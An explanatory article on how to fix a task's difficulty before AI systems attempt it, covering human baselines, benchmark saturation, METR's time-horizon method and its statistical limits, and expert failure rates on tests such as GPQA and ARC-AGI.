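# Measuring How Hard a Task Is Before AI Systems Attempt It

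## What it means to fix a task's difficulty in advance

Researchers usually describe an AI system's abilities by the tasks it can finish. A *task* is a piece of work with instructions and a way to decide whether the result is right, such as solving an algebra problem, fixing a bug in a program, or reading the time from a photograph of a clock. A *benchmark* is a collection of such tasks, and a system's *success rate* is the share it gets right. A success rate of 60% means little unless you know how hard the tasks were, so anyone who reports AI progress also makes a claim about difficulty, usually without stating it.

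One can judge how hard a task is by timing people on it, counting how many fail, or asking an expert. One can also look at which AI systems fail it, since those results are already available, but difficulty measured that way falls whenever AI improves. A *difficulty anchor* is a measure of a task's difficulty that is fixed before the AI results are in and does not depend on them.

### Human baselines and saturation

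In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described what usually happens to a benchmark. AI models do poorly when it first appears. Developers then improve the models, and scores climb until they reach 100% or a "noise ceiling", the best score that mistakes in the benchmark itself allow.

To give scores meaning, researchers often add a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, expresses the best model's score as a percentage of that baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, this percentage rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The best model in 2025 therefore roughly matched people, but did not necessarily solve every task.

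A human baseline is hard to interpret without a description of the people who produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 vision-language benchmarks and found human baselines for 49, only one of which stated a time limit.

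*Saturation* is the state of a test on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by subtracting the fifth-best model's score from the best model's and dividing by the expected statistical error in that difference. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the top model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth scores 94%, the expected error is about 3.2 percentage points, R is about 0.31 and the index is 0.91. If the scores are 60% and 40%, the index is practically zero.

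The index measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster, so five models stuck at 30% would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and reserve "saturation" for clustering near the ceiling. Reaching the human baseline does not count as saturation either, because systems that all beat people may still differ from one another. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that this difference was not statistically significant.

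### How a definition of "hard" can hide progress

When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one. They can then easily start treating the old tasks as if they had never been hard.

Suppose a panel lists ten tasks and calls them hard because no AI system can do them. A year later, a system solves four, and the panel relabels those as easy because a machine can now do them. Six hard tasks remain, none of which the system has solved. The next year it solves three more, and the panel relabels those too, leaving three hard tasks, all unsolved. The system has now solved seven of the original ten tasks, but its success rate on hard tasks has stayed at zero.

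If "hard" means "no AI system has solved it", the success rate on hard tasks is zero by definition, so it gives no evidence about what the systems can do. Changing a task's rating because an AI system has solved it is called *post hoc reclassification*, and the broader habit of discounting whatever machines have learned to do is called the AI effect. A revised rating can be correct, for example if the task had a shortcut that nobody noticed or the answer was in the system's training data. But then there should be evidence of the shortcut or the leak beyond the fact that the system succeeded.

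Few researchers relabel tasks this crudely, but some published measures of difficulty have the same circularity. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of AI models that get it wrong. If six of eight models fail a problem, its difficulty is 0.75. If better models replaced those six, the same problem might have a difficulty of zero. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the models chosen, and when they study one model, they calculate difficulty from the others so that its own answers don't affect the rating. This precaution is sound for comparing a model with its contemporaries, but it doesn't help determine whether AI as a whole has improved, because all the models may have improved together.

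*Adversarial filtering*, building a test from only the questions that current AI systems fail, is a more mixed case. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as benchmarks made this way, and object that the filter biases any comparison with people. Once the questions are fixed, though, later gains on them are real. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI. The filter does distort the starting score, which is low because the builders removed the questions that AI systems could already answer.

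### Three tests of an anchor

To avoid circularity, a difficulty anchor should predate the AI results, come from measuring something other than AI systems, and use the same unit for every task.

Fixing a task's difficulty before AI systems attempt it guards against hindsight, since a problem looks simpler once one has seen it solved. Kwa and colleagues wrote a set of 66 software tasks, each taking a person between one and thirty seconds, before seeing any AI system attempt them, and tuned their prompts on a separate set. But a co-author of the paper, writing for METR (2026), conceded that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly builds tasks that are beyond present models but perhaps within reach of models a year or two away. Knowledge of AI results can therefore influence which tasks are chosen even if it doesn't affect how each task is rated.

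Measuring difficulty without testing AI systems normally means measuring people, but one can also examine the task itself. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wanted an alternative to item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. They argued that these estimates depend strongly on which systems took the test. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which grades how much a question demands of one ability, from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about what a character falsely believes might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to the 16,108 questions in their collection, but a question's rating does not change when another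 AI system solves it.

Most difficulty labels have no common unit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and LingOly, a set of language puzzles, each have five difficulty levels. Nothing makes level 4 in one equal to level 4 in the other. As a result, Rein said in the AXRP interview, people compared the simple benchmarks of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 by feel, and reached different conclusions about how far AI had come because they started from different assumptions. Measuring tasks by the minutes a person needs to complete them puts simple and hard benchmarks on one scale. In the METR task set, for example, a person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names and eight hours to speed up a trading simulation with custom graphics-card code.

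People can agree on a unit of difficulty without agreeing on which aspect of difficulty it should measure. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but most people would call the equation harder because far fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. An anchor in years of schooling would rank the two problems differently from an anchor in minutes, and both anchors could pass all three tests.

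### An anchor can be independent and still irrelevant

None of the tests checks whether the anchor predicts what is difficult for machines. Long multiplication shows that the two can differ widely. Multiplying an n-digit number by an m-digit number on paper takes about n × m single-digit multiplications, so two five-digit numbers need 25 and a ten-digit number times a two-digit number needs 20. Timing people on hundreds of such problems, years before building any machine, would give an excellent anchor, measured in minutes. A simple pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can multiply the two five-digit numbers, because the answer has at most ten digits. It fails on the other problem, which is quicker for a person, because the answer has at least eleven. The calculator's success depends on the length of the answer and has almost nothing to do with how long a person needs.

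*Moravec's paradox* is the claim that the tasks people find easy and hard are roughly reversed for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent, so people see and move superbly without noticing the effort.

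Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a clearer pair of examples. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil thinks this surprises people because they judge a skill's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than ordinary ones. Nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well, so those skills seem easy, while chess, where ability varies widely, seems hard. If that is right, any anchor that rests on human impressions may reflect how much people differ from one another rather than how hard the task is.

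How far the paradox holds is disputed. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample from all tasks and plot their difficulty for humans against their difficulty for machines. Researchers talk about the tasks that interest them, and so pass over the many that are easy for both (playing noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting share prices). Without those two groups, the plot is bound to slope downwards. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved performance around 2012.

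The argument about selection seems right, and it fits the few figures available. On two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues compared difficulty ratings derived from people with the share of AI models that failed. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If problems that are harder for people were generally easier for AI, the correlations would have been negative. But competition mathematics is a narrow field, and the mismatches Moravec had in mind, which are between fields, persist. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, describes a benchmark of 50 games and web tasks that penalizes late actions and on which language models do very badly.

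*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3% of analogue clock faces correctly when the ClockBench test appeared in September 2025, and 66.7% a year later. People scored 89.1%, though only five of them supplied that baseline. Human performance was a poor guide to the models' initial scores, but because the baseline stayed fixed, it shows how much they improved. A baseline that is independent of the models is enough to record their progress, but predicting which tasks they will be able to do next also requires it to be relevant to what makes tasks hard for them.

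### The kinds of anchor, and who needs them

Researchers time skilled people on a task and use the time taken as its difficulty. They also give tasks to qualified people and measure the share who get them wrong. They use contest results, the prices paid for jobs, or the years a problem has gone unsolved as evidence of the effort people have already spent. They ask experts to rate a task or predict when a machine will be able to do it, and they record the date of the answer. A few researchers assess the task alone, using rubrics like those of Zhou and colleagues or counting the fewest computational steps a solution needs.

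Forecasters need anchors because they extend a trend, and the trend needs an axis that stays put. On the relabelled list of ten tasks a forecaster would see a flat line at zero and project more of the same. Kwa and colleagues could place 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on one curve because human working time meant the same thing for all of them. (They summarise each model by its *time horizon*, the human completion time of tasks at which they expect it to succeed half the time.)

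The stakes are higher for safety frameworks, in which AI developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards must apply. Many developers have committed to deciding on safeguards by measuring specific abilities. If the threshold is success at "hard" laboratory or hacking tasks, and a task stops being hard once a system solves it, no system will ever reach the threshold. Governments rely on the same kinds of measurement. Akhtar and Reuel, in slides on their saturation study, cite Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act and argue that regulation needs stable measurement tools. The measure of difficulty must also be relevant to AI systems, because a dangerous task that takes an expert months could turn out to be easy for a machine.

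A test with sound difficulty ratings can still become too easy for the strongest AI systems. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The human times were as valid as before, but the set had too few long tasks to measure those systems.

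## Timing people on the same tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI ability based on how long tasks take people. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and times them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and works out how quickly a system's chance of success falls as the human time grows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes the method in full. METR has since enlarged the task set and corrected some of the statistics. Most of the remaining doubts about the measure concern the human times.

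### The tasks and the people who attempt them

METR draws its tasks from three collections. SWAA contains 66 very short software tasks that METR wrote for the project. HCAST has longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one minute to thirty hours. RE-Bench contains a few machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, and METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 in January with version 1.1.

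A one-minute task might be to give a simple fact from Wikipedia. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Tasks that someone might pay for as standalone projects start at around an hour. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

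The baseliners (the people METR recruits to attempt the tasks) are professionals in the relevant fields with about five years of experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A program scores the result. If the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a target that the baseliner works towards and the AI system must reach.

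Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. One very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than it affects the ordinary average. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR estimated that switching to the ordinary average would make task times about 25% longer.

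METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks that have no usable human time, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated tasks at 29% of 228, or about 66. In the 2025 paper it was 21 out of 169, or about 12%, so the task set has become more dependent on estimates as it has grown.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, the curve is

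log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or "log-odds", which is zero when the chance of success is 50%. On the right, log₂(t) is the number of times you have to double one minute to get t, so it is 6 for a 64-minute task. The number α is the system's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that make the system's record of successes and failures most probable.

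Suppose the fit gives α = 6 and β = 1. The system's chances are then as follows.

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 32 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 256 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. Setting 6 − log₂(t) = 0 gives t = 2⁶, or 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39. Setting 6 − log₂(t) = 1.39 gives log₂(t) = 4.61, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

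Real systems have flatter curves than this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.5 and 0.7. If β were 0.6 and the 50% horizon stayed at 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would drop to 13 minutes, but the system would have a 23% chance of completing a 256-minute task. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability on shorter tasks.

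Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits α and β separately for each system, but in a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that using one β for all systems gave better predictions on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirm this, though they dispute the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

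The method resembles item response theory, but it bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it instead of on the test-takers' answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an alternative measure of AI progress, has no external unit like human time. It can therefore combine many benchmarks that nobody has timed, but its scores are harder to interpret.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system with that horizon has even odds on average across two-hour tasks, but its odds on a particular task can be much better or worse. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results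 on the rest.

METR plots horizons against release dates to find the trend. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days over those years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this figure more than any single system's horizon, because tasks that are unusually easy for AI raise every system's horizon together and hardly change the rate of growth.

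### Failed and unfinished attempts

Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR discards failed attempts, so it loses nearly half of its data on the longer tasks. The remaining times come from people who finished, who were probably faster than average. Suppose two of four people finish a task, in one hour and two hours, and the other two give up after five hours. METR would ignore the failures and record a length of about 1.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times.

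METR replies that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so giving up after five hours is poor evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for events that have not happened by the time observation stops, would treat each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. METR acknowledges that this would increase the estimated task lengths. Longer estimates would give AI systems longer horizons, so on this point METR's published figures are more likely too low than too high.

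Time limits cause a related problem. If a researcher stops everyone at eight hours, a task that normally takes twelve can only produce failures or the times of unusually quick people. For RE-Bench, METR avoids this by fixing the time and measuring how much people achieve in it. It rates every problem at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. An AI system that reaches the mark has matched about eight hours of human work, even if a perfect solution would take a person weeks.

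This works well for problems with an open-ended score, such as making a program run faster. It doesn't help with tasks that people either solve or fail, and it can't measure how long a week-long task takes. The tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, so METR had little direct evidence about longer tasks.

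### Newcomers and regular staff

Baseliners start each task unfamiliar with it. A contractor fixing a program must first learn how its parts fit together, which a maintainer already knows. Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of METR's own software issues and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

METR does not correct for this. It tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it accepts that its times probably overstate what an expert who knows the project would need. Some evidence suggests that contractors are the right comparison. On those internal issues, AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is plausible because an AI system also starts without knowing the project, but the evidence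 comes from only a few issues.

How long a task takes depends on the person's skill as well as their context. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. It estimates that using a different reasonable convention for human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

The choice of people can affect the trend too. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of around 70 days from these estimates, compared with 143 days from their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suggest that the annotators may have underestimated how long contractors would need for the easier repairs. If the estimates are too short for easy tasks but about right for hard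 ones, a system that moves from the easy tasks to the hard ones appears to have gone through more doublings than it has.

### Estimated times for long tasks

The human times are least reliable for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest AI systems. Version 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

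For its March note, METR worked out how large the errors are likely to be. It compared different people's times on the same task, and it compared earlier estimates with the times of successful human attempts on tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four hours or 64. Repeated attempts reduce the error. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

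Random errors partly cancel out in the middle of the range, where many tasks have similar lengths, but not at the top. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too long by chance, so a system that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a case with no errors. For example, if adding as much error as the data already contain raises a horizon by 40%, removing the original error should divide it by 1.4, a cut of about 29%. METR estimated that a correction would lower the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything between zero and 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task above eight hours as taking exactly eight, which lowered recent systems' horizons by 10–15%.

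In its January note, METR defends using estimates by arguing that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of two or three times has little effect on the doubling time. The note also includes an objection from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that if people consistently misjudge the length of long tasks, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The objection has become more serious since then, because the newest systems fall in the part of that range that depends on estimates.

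The shortage of long tasks also makes the results sensitive to details of the calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered record was better than the real one. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the set, the same model's horizon dropped to just over seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five RE-Bench problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

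METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, so its confidence intervals for single systems are wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives this wide range as a reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally, despite working at METR and considering its benchmarks among the best available.

### A reanalysis of the trend

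*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, recalculates the trend without treating the human times as exact. It accounts for failed attempts, the small number of attempts behind each time, and the uncertainty of estimates for tasks that no human completed, all of which METR's calculation ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

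The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already were. The increase from counting failures is about as large as the reduction METR expects from correcting the errors in long tasks, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall.

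The doubling time stays the same if the recorded human times are all wrong by the same proportion. Suppose the best system's horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in two years. That is four doublings, or one every six months. If the true human times were all 40% longer than the recorded ones, the true horizons would be 1.4 and 22.4 hours. The ratio is still 16, so the doubling time is still six months.

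An error that grows with task length would change the result. For example, stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. If the people who attempted the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks, the one-hour group would have needed 32 hours for them. The system would then have gone through five doublings in two years, one every 4.8 months, and METR would have understated the rate of progress.

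### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's task set was nearly saturated, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a same-day MIT Technology Review report on the update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones.

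*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time. Most of this acceleration was already visible in January, when METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The press accounts give the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to METR's January estimate and well below the original paper's figure.

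The update also changes how METR establishes difficulty. Most tasks in version 1.1 had measured human times, but Faisal reports that the times in the new set are mostly estimates. METR can still use an estimate as an independent measure of difficulty if it fixes the estimate before testing the AI systems. METR found that most estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, but it based this on tasks that people had completed, few of which took longer than a day. The finding doesn't show how accurately experts can estimate the time for a task that takes a week or a month.

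Errors in these estimates could substantially distort a doubling time measured over a short period. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon takes about 8.4 months to grow from eight hours to 40. If experts judged the eight-hour tasks correctly but the supposed 40-hour tasks really took 20, the horizon would have doubled only 1.3 times in those 8.4 months, and the true doubling time would be more than six months. The same mistake would matter far less to a doubling time measured since 2019, because it would remove only one doubling out of many.

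For some of the new tasks, METR compares the quality of the work instead of how long it takes. It asked AI systems to design evaluations for its own researchers to use, and its staff scored the results. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A time horizon requires a clear point at which a task is finished, and people may disagree about whether an evaluation design or a judgement about an argument is finished.

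### People who no longer work without AI

METR could replace the estimates by timing people on the longer tasks, but this would take a lot of people's time. The 2025 paper included just over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, or about three hours each. Four attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,800 hours, nearly twice that total. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, about half of those attempts would yield no usable time.

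Even with enough money, METR would have to find skilled people willing to work without AI. It has already had trouble doing this in its randomised trials of how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some of their work with AI and some without. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. Its newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up considerably, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. This left the study with too much of the work on which AI helps least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed.

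Baselining differs somewhat because METR pays contractors to do tasks it has chosen. Still, developers who won't give up AI for an afternoon of ordinary work are unlikely to give it up for a week to work on someone else's problem. Those who agree to work without AI may not be typical of their profession. People who have relied on AI for years may also have become slower without it, in which case unaided times from 2027 would not be comparable with those from 2024. METR has not measured either effect.

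Allowing baseliners to use AI would make recruitment easier, but the measured times would then fall whenever AI improved. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours alone, four hours with the AI tools of 2026 and one hour with those of 2028. If METR timed people with the current tools each year, the task's rating would drop from four hours to one by 2028, and a system that could do the task by itself would get credit for one hour of work instead of ten. This would have the same effect as relabelling a hard task as easy because a machine had solved it.

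Many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard even to say how long one task took. Someone who supervises four tasks during an eight-hour day has spent eight hours on each by the clock, or two hours on each if you divide the day by four. Neither number is the time they would have needed to do the task alone.

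## Counting how often experts fail

METR discards failed attempts and rates a task by how long the successful ones took. Another measure of difficulty is the *expert failure rate*, the share of qualified people who attempt a task and get it wrong. If 20 chemists try a question and 13 get it wrong, the rate is 65%. Unlike working time, the failure rate separates long multiplication from a simple differential equation, which far fewer people can solve.

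A failure rate is meaningful only alongside the conditions that produced it. If most chemists fail a question when given ten minutes, few may fail it when given a day, and fewer still if they can also search the web. Pay affects how long people keep trying. Researchers therefore need to report who took part, how long they had, which tools they could use, what they earned and how the answers were scored.

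### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

Before joining METR, David Rein led the team that created GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Their low score shows that the questions require expertise and not just patient searching.

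Guessing makes the gap between experts and non-experts look smaller than it is, since picking at random scores 25% on average. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest. Their expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4. The non-experts' score of 34% gives a k of 12%, and the experts' score of 65% gives 53%. On this simple model, the experts knew more than four times as many answers as the non-experts.

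Most published AI results on GPQA use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein's team kept a question only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts didn't, so those experts automatically have a perfect score on Diamond. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, two experts would both be right on about 42% of the questions, and new experts would still score 65% on those. Real questions vary in difficulty, so new experts would probably do somewhat better than 65%, but there is no reason to expect 100%.

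Experts who rechecked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) also disagreed with the question writers, often enough to mark seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. If the official answers to those seven are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 96%.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when GPQA came out in 2023. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

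### Virologists and laboratory problems

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Forecasters have tried to predict AI scores on it, and developers use it in safety decisions. The virologists who supply its human baseline are given questions in their own specialties. Otherwise the baseline would be too low, because someone who has spent a career on one family of viruses may never have used the methods needed for another.

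OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The average human score was 40%, a failure rate of 60%. Every AI model in the comparison did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best. Those scores date from August 2025, and models well behind the leaders can now match experts on this kind of question. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open model that did no better than other open models roughly matched the expert baseline on the 101 Virology Capabilities Test questions without images.

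An expert baseline also depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. For a different test, OpenAI asked 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to find errors in 108 experimental protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, while their consensus scored 54%. A model that scored 48% would therefore beat the median scientist but not the group. In August 2025, all the models in the comparison scored below both figures.

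### The ARC-AGI panels

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that ordinary people should be able to solve without special knowledge. The right baseliners are therefore members of the public, and they are expected to fail rarely. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

Two people set the human baseline for the first version's private puzzles, scoring 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) later gave each public puzzle to ten random people online, who had three tries each. Of these puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one person.

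Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles for the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, on 407 members of the public in a supervised room. Participants earned $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual grids and got 62% right. That figure probably understates what people can do, because looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, even if the person then moved on. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two tries.

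In May 2025, the best AI models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that reached 87% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics cards and no internet access.

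Whether the best AI system's 91% beats people depends on the human figure you choose. On the puzzles that Chollet and colleagues kept, people succeeded in 66% of attempts at individual grids, or 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle. The AI system is well above both. But each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the human score could also be given as 100%, which is above the AI system's. The 100% is a panel's combined score, and a single member may score much less. *ARCANA* (2026), a similar benchmark of 200 puzzles, reports both kinds of figure for its six participants. On average, a participant solved 69% of the puzzles, while 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two participants.

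The third version replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, describes tests with 486 people, ten for each game. The Foundation asked players to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. It accepted a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first encounter with it. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the limit. Players earned $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to leave hard games for easier ones. The Foundation excluded the sessions where people did this most blatantly.

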